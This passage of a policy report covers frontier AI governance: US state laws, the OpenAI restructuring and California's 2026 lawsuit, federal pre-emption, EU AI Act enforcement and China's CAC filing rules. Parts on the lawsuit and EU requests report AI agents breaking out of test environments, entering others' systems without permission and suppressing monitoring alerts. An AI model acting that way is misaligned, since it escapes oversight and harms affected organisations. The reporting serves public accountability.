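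### Auditors in the newer laws

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended version while calling for a federal law.

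In both California and New York, legislators passed a rule that could have stopped a release, but the governor prevented it from becoming law. The requirements that did become law are mostly duties to disclose.

Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checks. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These could help outsiders more than another published framework, because an auditor can compare what a company has written with what it does. But Anthropic and OpenAI each released several models in 2026, so a developer could launch and replace a model between annual audits.

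California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification of AI, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification under public supervision, sponsored SB 813. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, and her original version also let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

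These laws begin to define who counts as an auditor, which the Accord leaves open. A register lets journalists and consumer groups look up the firm that approved a company's controls. But it doesn't ensure that the auditor is competent or willing to challenge the company, and rights groups will also want to know what the company asked the auditor to examine.

### The coalition that contested OpenAI's restructuring

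Outside groups have had more effect on OpenAI through charity law than through any AI law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board controlled the commercial company that made ChatGPT. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept a stake in the company but lost control of it.

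On 9 April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and halt its for-profit transition. LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation led the coalition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and the attorney general enforces that rule. The coalition's petition, San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose and that Bonta should have its charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. OpenAI replied that it intended to strengthen the nonprofit and was "not selling it".

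In May OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control after discussions with nonprofit groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where the company is incorporated, according to WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). OpenAI's announcement credited both civic leaders and the two offices. The company still wanted a new structure, and it defended its record in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, arguing that it had adapted its structure to pursue its mission against competitors focused on private gain (OpenAI, 2025).

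The case is one of the best-documented examples of civil-society influence on a frontier developer, because the groups' demand is dated, OpenAI changed its plan within weeks, and the company said what led to the change. The groups could not have achieved this alone. Both attorneys general had been reviewing the plan for months and could have sued to stop it. The change also concerned who controls OpenAI, and no model's release depended on it. The coalition did not get its larger demand, the transfer of the assets.

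The attorneys general did the most to bring safety into the negotiations. In September 2025 Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, warned OpenAI about dangerous conversations between ChatGPT and its users, including a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

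The following month they allowed a revised plan, under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Bonta signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying a report by Politico). Delaware's terms let this committee, the Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter, demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standard. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

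The two states thus gave legal backing to a body that can block a launch. Outside groups have no seat on it, but they can complain to the attorneys general if they think it isn't doing its job. In May 2026 the coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition's requests, listed in a press release from the Economic Security Project, included an evaluation of whether the foundation was keeping its commitments and was independent enough to oversee the company. Bonta did not publicly reopen the agreement, and he began an investigation only after the Hugging Face breach.

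### California's suit against OpenAI

In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, a Republican, also responded to the breach by telling OpenAI to preserve everything connected with it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, alleging that it ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement. A bipartisan group of eight states followed in October.

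On 16 November Bonta filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the legislature made this law deliberately broad to cover new kinds of misconduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

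The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53 or the 2025 agreement.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and to develop and test its models safely. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, the penalty would be at most about $200,000 for each defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far larger. The order matters more for releases than the money does, because a judge who set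 conditions for testing could affect what OpenAI does with a model months before launch, when most outsiders have no influence.

The evidence in press accounts of the complaint comes largely from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office, which had subpoenaed it in October, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites an OpenAI report from early October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public summary of METR and Redwood Research's review of that monitoring appeared the same month, so the two groups may have contributed indirectly. None of the accounts reports that Bonta relied on an outside evaluator's finding. However, AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers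 had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. OpenAI could also argue, though it has not done so explicitly, that if a state uses a developer's disclosures against it, other developers may disclose less. The counterargument is that voluntary disclosure was never reliable, and that a subpoena produced, or at least accompanied, a figure that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

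The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. California cities and counties used the same theory against makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a case against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Lead paint had harmed children in many homes, whereas the known victims of OpenAI's agents are mostly organisations, and much of the danger Bonta describes lies in the future. The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional, because OpenAI had assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on either claim.

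California also has a financial reason to be cautious with AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, and his office has also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

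### Federal attempts to override state law

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called pre-emption. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry have tried to use pre-emption to replace state AI rules with a single national approach, but they have repeatedly failed to get it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt at pre-emption, in a defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left it out of the bill.

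On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. By May 2026 the task force existed, but Commerce's list and several other steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules pre-empt conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

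The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, has opposed each step. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC has a strong case about the order, since a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. But the federal government can ask a judge to strike down a state law, and the prospect of a long case may change a legislature's mind.

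Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 law on unfair automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, which are central concerns of the ethics community. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had disliked parts of the original law since he signed it, so the suits were not the only pressure. xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers reveal their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

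Supporters of pre-emption say companies can't sensibly build one model to fit fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The count of bills also overstates the burden on frontier developers, because only a few of those laws concern how they build models.

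Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a conference that the same model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game, so the agencies that already oversee each industry should regulate its uses. MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that he thinks Washington should first define what belongs to interstate commerce and then leave the rest to the states.

In June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that offered mandatory audits in exchange for pre-emption. States would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI systems, though they could still have regulated how those systems are used. Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1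 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The draft would have required more of companies on audits than any state law. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One reason for caution was that the audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Outside groups would also have lost the ability to influence AI law through state legislatures, where they had helped write SB 53.

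Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would turn those laws into federal ones. The bill would leave general state laws in place, so an attorney general could probably still bring a case like Bonta's.

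The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep any law that is more protective. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

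A federal floor would suit most outside groups, who could keep asking state legislatures for more. Industry would gain much less, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. New York's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but it is harder to compare a law that requires a yearly audit with one that requires fuller public disclosure. Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him on their own.

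## Brussels: a seat in the drafting and a path to enforcement

The European Union already has a single binding law that covers frontier models, the AI Act, while Congress is still debating one. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. Its strictest rules for models concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

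These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) explains that only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for finished AI products. The Act covers a model only if its provider places it on the European market, so it may not cover the internal OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

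### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes providers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can sign the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

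In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The nine responsible for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

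Participants could attend working-group meetings and send written comments on each draft. They had little time, since the third draft came out on 11 March and comments were due by 30 March. The experts decided what went into the text, but they gave reasons for some of their main choices, so participants learned more about what happened to their advice than people who comment on a company's policy usually do.

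### The demotion of fundamental rights

The third draft left only four risks that companies had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, previously compulsory, became optional, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* points out. A company could therefore have followed the Code without checking whether its model treated people unfairly.

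More than 15 organisations and experts protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. 5Rights Foundation's *the EU's Code of Practice for General Purpose AI cannot abandon children* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Avaaz Foundation among the signatories. The letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also objected that the draft had made the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the four working groups, complained separately that the draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

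Both sides could find support in the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The drafters seem to have reasoned that a model doesn't need exceptional abilities to discriminate. They also argued that other rules, including the EU's data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for finished products, dealt with such harms better. But the definition also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic. Members of the European Parliament who had led the negotiations on the Act wrote to Virkkunen to make a similar point.

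CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered both of the drafters' points. It argued that existing laws do not cover the risks that come from the models themselves. It also cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If prejudice can grow with a model's abilities, it is harder to dismiss discrimination as unrelated to them. One study of one dialect can't show that this happens generally, but it is a good reason to make companies check.

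The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed the critics' objections. When a company looks for systemic risks, it must now consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The company still decides whether any of these is a systemic risk in its own model, but it must always assess the original four systemic risks.

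Within four months of the letter, the text changed in the direction requested in it, so the letter probably had some influence. But the parliamentary negotiators wanted much the same thing, and the drafters did not say whose objections had persuaded them. WITNESS, a human-rights group that took part in the drafting, welcomed the final version as more balanced. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, its policy manager still regretted that private-sector interests had come before requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

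### Who had the drafters' ear

An April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge of the drafting. Most other participants submitted questions through an online tool, where they could vote for one another's questions but had little chance of a real exchange. The European Commission was open about the workshops. Its *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* offers dedicated sessions to model providers and to member states, and adds that the experts "plan to" invite civil society to extra ones. The third draft had already demoted fundamental rights.

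It makes sense to meet developers separately, since they know which tests are feasible and would have to run them. But rights groups can't answer developers' objections without knowing what they are. Publishing minutes of the workshops would have helped, and the experts could still have gotten technical advice.

The two campaign groups also said that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. They took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision. In spring 2026 she named three current inquiries involving AI, none of them about the consultancies (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

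One of the three did concern the Code. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on a model's energy consumption, while the Code seems to allow exemptions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, and asked the Commission to be clearer. She can obtain a reply from the Commission but can't make it rewrite the Code.

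Industry had the opposite complaint. When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI said the copyright chapter went too far. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the experts found the right balance, but most of the leading American developers signed, which suggests that the duties were bearable.

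The drafting in Brussels was still unusually open for rules on frontier models. Any outsider could read successive drafts, see what had changed and object while changes could still be reversed, whereas the White House keeps its review framework private.

### The duty to use external evaluators

Civil-society groups and independent evaluators had a lot to gain from the rule on external testing in particular. Under the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final Code keeps a similar duty, requiring signatories to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk.

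The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. Evaluators need technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the company gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more access than an ordinary API provides but less than an embedded assessment does, because the Code does not require the company to show evaluators how it uses the model internally.

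The company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. One is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because the company would have to show that the model's greater abilities had not made it more dangerous. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model is much more likely to qualify.

The other exception applies when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the Code, the company should start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, some good-faith searches will fail, but a company could also make failure more likely by giving short notice or offering poor terms.

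In either case the company must justify itself to the AI Office in a report on the model, which it normally submits by launch. A company that does use evaluators must explain why it chose them and include any reports they have made available. The AI Office can therefore check whether the company has used an exception properly, but it does not approve the launch, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

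Once a model is on sale, the Code also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to it for research. Companies select these evaluators using criteria they must publish. They may not retaliate against the evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators handle users' data responsibly and follow the company's disclosure policy. This protection against retaliation is stronger than what Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly offer in their own arrangements with evaluators.

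### An imagined complaint

Suppose an anti-racism group in Brussels tests a new frontier model and finds that it gives lower marks to job applicants who write in a dialect common among immigrants. Dozens of recruitment products use the model. The group believes the developer never looked for the problem and so neglected its duty to assess systemic risks. The table traces this finding through the Act, based on the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement.

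| Step | Who may start it | What the group is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office about a model (Article 89) | A business that builds products on the model | No answer, since it cannot file one itself |
| Complaint to a national authority (Article 85) | Anyone, though it is unsettled whether this covers models | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| Opinion from the Advisory Forum (Article 67) | The Commission or the member states' AI Board, by requesting one | No answer |
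| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the Scientific Panel | No answer, though the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to act |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, sometimes at the panel's request | No answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The Commission | No answer |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93), or a fine (Article 101) | The Commission | No answer |

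The group would probably start with the AI Office's online complaint form. The form covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. If the group reported such a breach anyway, it would get a reference number and a notice that the complaint was outside the office's remit. With the group's consent, the office might refer the matter to a national authority, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*.

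Complaints about models go through a separate channel, which the Commission opened on 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) reserves it for "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The group could look for a recruitment firm willing to complain, but few small firms will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. An NGO that runs its own advice chatbot on the model might also qualify, though it would have to convince the Commission.

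Public-interest organisations may also complain about a product instead of the model it runs on when one company has made both, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms in its guidance. That wouldn't help much with this finding yet, because the Act's rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027.

That leaves the national authorities. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the "relevant" market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if its own work requires it. The Future of Life Institute thinks "relevant" could mean the authority in the complainant's country, in which case the group could complain about a model there. No court or regulator has confirmed this reading. The word could equally refer to whichever authority supervises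 the product, and then no authority could receive a complaint purely about a model.

The authority must take a valid complaint about a frontier model into account, but it does not have to explain what it decided. The complainant has no equivalent of the rights in the EU's data-protection law, which requires a regulator to report on progress or the outcome within three months and lets the complainant go to court if it doesn't.

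An employee of the developer would be in a better position than the group. In November 2025, the AI Office launched a whistleblower channel for people professionally connected to a provider, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report a breach of the model rules anonymously, answer follow-up questions and track their report's progress. EU law has also protected them against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). That protection may do little for someone fired in San Francisco by an American company.

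### The forum and the panel

If its complaint stalls, the group can turn to two advisory bodies that the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. One of them, the Advisory Forum, is the Act's formal channel for civil society. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. It appointed them nine months after applications closed. In April, 35 organisations and researchers complained that communities at risk from AI were going unheard during the delay, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026).

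*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a nonprofit law centre that has a member on the forum, counts 36 registered nonprofits among the members, about a fifth. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. A fifth would seem too low if these were the only non-commercial members, but the count may leave out universities and other public bodies.

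At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum elected two chairs, one for each kind of interest: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum also adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The anti-racism group could ask a sympathetic member to raise its finding. The forum might then draw the AI Office's attention to discrimination by models in general, but it cannot open a case against a company.

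The Scientific Panel has more power. Its 60 experts may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers or take instructions from anyone. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. People from the Responsible AI communities thus have official roles in enforcing the law, though they serve in a personal capacity.

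The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be classed as having systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 experts must support an alert, which has to set out the facts and reasons. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) adds that a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but that the AI Office may refuse the request.

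The two-week deadline makes an alert the fastest way to get a decision from the AI Office, but the Office may decide to do nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* shows that the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The group has no right to a hearing before the panel. It would have to persuade an expert to take up its evidence, and that expert would have to persuade 30 others that bias against one dialect is a risk to the whole Union. As of December 2026, the panel is not known to have issued any alert.

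### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission can act without an alert or a complaint, and so far it has done so. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name, and covered security, monitoring after launch and independent external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

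In September the Commission linked such requests to incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. Its spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the danger that Mikita Balesni had campaigned against inside OpenAI. The Commission did not say what had prompted that question.

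A company that ignores a request from the Commission about a model, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine. This makes the Commission the only body in the EU whose questions about the risks of frontier models developers must answer. The answers are largely confidential, though, so a group whose finding led to a request might never learn what the company said.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the company has to give them access. An organisation like METR could in principle do this work, with a legal right of access that it lacks elsewhere. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and has named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission had not announced any model evaluations by early December.

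In the last and strongest step, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have fined a model provider or restricted a model in its first four months of enforcement.

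Civil-society groups have pressed the Commission to be bolder. Shortly before its powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that helped to organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The requests for information followed within weeks. The letter may have contributed, but the breakouts that summer also gave the Commission an obvious reason to send them.

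The Future Society and two other groups sent another letter to EU leaders in November. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report, such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

The Commission has reasons to be careful. An official told Soares that it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and rules this new may not survive a badly prepared court case. In July, when Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A group that brings the Commission a finding about an American model is asking it to take a diplomatic risk as well as a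 legal one.

Delay also favours the companies. A draft regulation from October sets out how the AI Office would handle cases about AI systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the office would have five years to impose a fine, that six kinds of investigative step would restart this period, and that the total could not exceed ten years. Companies often replace a frontier model within months. A fine years later might still make a developer more careful with its next model, but it would not help the applicants the old model had marked down.

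### The Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, including hiring software, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own model and for AI built into very large online platforms. A complaint about ChatGPT therefore goes to Brussels instead of a national authority that might have been more willing to act.

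The Omnibus left the main duties of model providers in place, so most of the delay hurts people who worry about present harms.

Civil society had much less say in the Omnibus than in the Code. Before publishing its proposal in November 2025, the Commission took written evidence from the public for about four weeks. More than 120 organisations asked it to halt the wider package of changes to digital law, but it went ahead. The Advisory Forum should have been the natural place to discuss the amendments, but, as ECNL points out, it did not exist until June 2026. Governments and the Parliament therefore negotiated the text without structured advice from outsiders.

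Campaigners did gain one new rule in the Omnibus, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added it to the Commission's original proposal after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. The March 2025 letter had warned about both harms. The scandal probably did more than the letter to change legislators' minds, but its signatories had already explained why voluntary measures would not be enough.

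The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This gives them a far more direct way to get a product off the market than the rules for models do. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines on applying it, which may affect how far the ban covers general-purpose chatbots.

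## Beijing: expert advice inside a system of state approval

In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state agency that also polices online speech, must review and approve a new chatbot before a company can offer it to the public. The AI Office in Brussels, by contrast, does not approve launches. Outside experts and groups in China can therefore influence a release most by shaping the rules and tests that the CAC applies. Legal scholars and technical experts often get to do this, but independent campaign groups rarely do.

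### From safety assessment to launch

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the basic rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A provider must assess a service's security and file the service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The authorities can refuse a filing.

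The provider first tests the service against a standard. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked words to the CAC's local office. Officials test the model with their own questions, and the national office then makes the final decision. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that the provider must separately file any conventional algorithms in the product. The details vary from case to case. The newsletter ChinaTalk found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing", and its sources sometimes contradicted one another.

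An app that only connects to a model already on the CAC's list can register with the local office instead, as Digital Policy Alert explains. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, 988 services had completed filing by 30 June 2026, up from 796 four months earlier, and 598 apps had registered, up from 481. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass, but not their test results or the names of services it rejects.

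A company that skips the procedure risks having its service taken down, especially if the service has many users or produces illegal content. Chambers notes that app stores also check for compliance before listing a service.

The standard comes from TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When people check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer, a limit that discourages companies from blocking every sensitive topic. A revised version became a national standard in 2025.

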